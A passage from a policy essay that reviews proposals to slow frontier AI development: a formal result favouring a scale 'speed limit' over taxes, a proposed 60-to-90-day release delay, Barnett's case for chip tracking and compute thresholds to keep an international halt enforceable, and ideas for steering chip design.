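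They prove that no tax or other rule in their model does better than the speed limit in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however lightly it weighs harm. Intuitively, the firm is more eager than society, so if it chooses to stay below the limit, it probably has a reason that society would share, and the regulator can safely let it. If the number of possible scales is finite, the speed limit is also the only rule that does this well and that the regulator would never later want to replace. That matters because a government can seldom bind its successors.

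The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose resemble this speed limit, especially since an agency could extend them if a new model looked dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that their result holds if society can use the extra time to make the technology safer, the main reason AI developers give for slowing down.

But the model has one firm, no foreign rival who ignores the rule, and one regulator who can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. It also assumes that the firm would lose money from a technology that proved harmful. The proof doesn't cover a company that could profit from such a technology while harming others, and that company's decision to go slowly would reveal less about the danger.

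### Keeping a halt possible

A speed limit works only while a government can enforce it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments might lose that ability. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development. His plan would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let foreign inspectors check compliance. People could keep using existing models.

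Training a model is easier to control than running it because training needs far more chips. Barnett puts the requirement for training a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas a few are enough to run the finished model. But better methods keep reducing the training requirement. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 400 after five years at the slow rate, or about 30 after two years at the fast rate. A government that can monitor a data centre with 100,000 chips could hardly monitor every office with 30.

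Barnett considers some losses almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can unlearn a better training method. A developer also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, since the weights of a leading open model fit into about a terabyte and ordinary training scatters copies across many machines. Losing track of chips or becoming dependent on AI as a society would be difficult to reverse. He is more hopeful about political obstacles, such as lobbying by AI companies or a state's refusal to allow inspections.

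On this account, the stage at which a developer stops matters more than how long it stops. Anthropic delayed pretraining, which put off the creation of a more capable model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after training it, so someone could still steal the model or use it inside the company.

Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to prepare now, even if they never order a halt. They would keep records of AI chips and require new ones to report their location. They would also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and encourage small buyers to rent computing power over the internet instead of owning chips. Developers would have to report what their models can do, and the United States and China would start exchanging information.

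He describes the costs as relatively small, but one deserves more attention than he gives it. Keeping chips in the hands of a few large companies would make inspection easier while also strengthening some of the companies he expects to lobby against restraint.

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay proposes steering investment towards other hardware. This would have been easier in 2022, because a government would now have to break the developers' long computing contracts or pay for them.

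Governments might have more success with the next generation of chips. They could use subsidies and purchasing rules to favour chips that run existing models cheaply but are poor at training new ones. Developers could then keep much of their current income, while more capable models would take longer and cost more to develop. This would not stop progress completely, because models can also become more capable by running for longer on each problem, as Barnett warns. Rivals abroad could also keep buying chips that are good at both training and running models.
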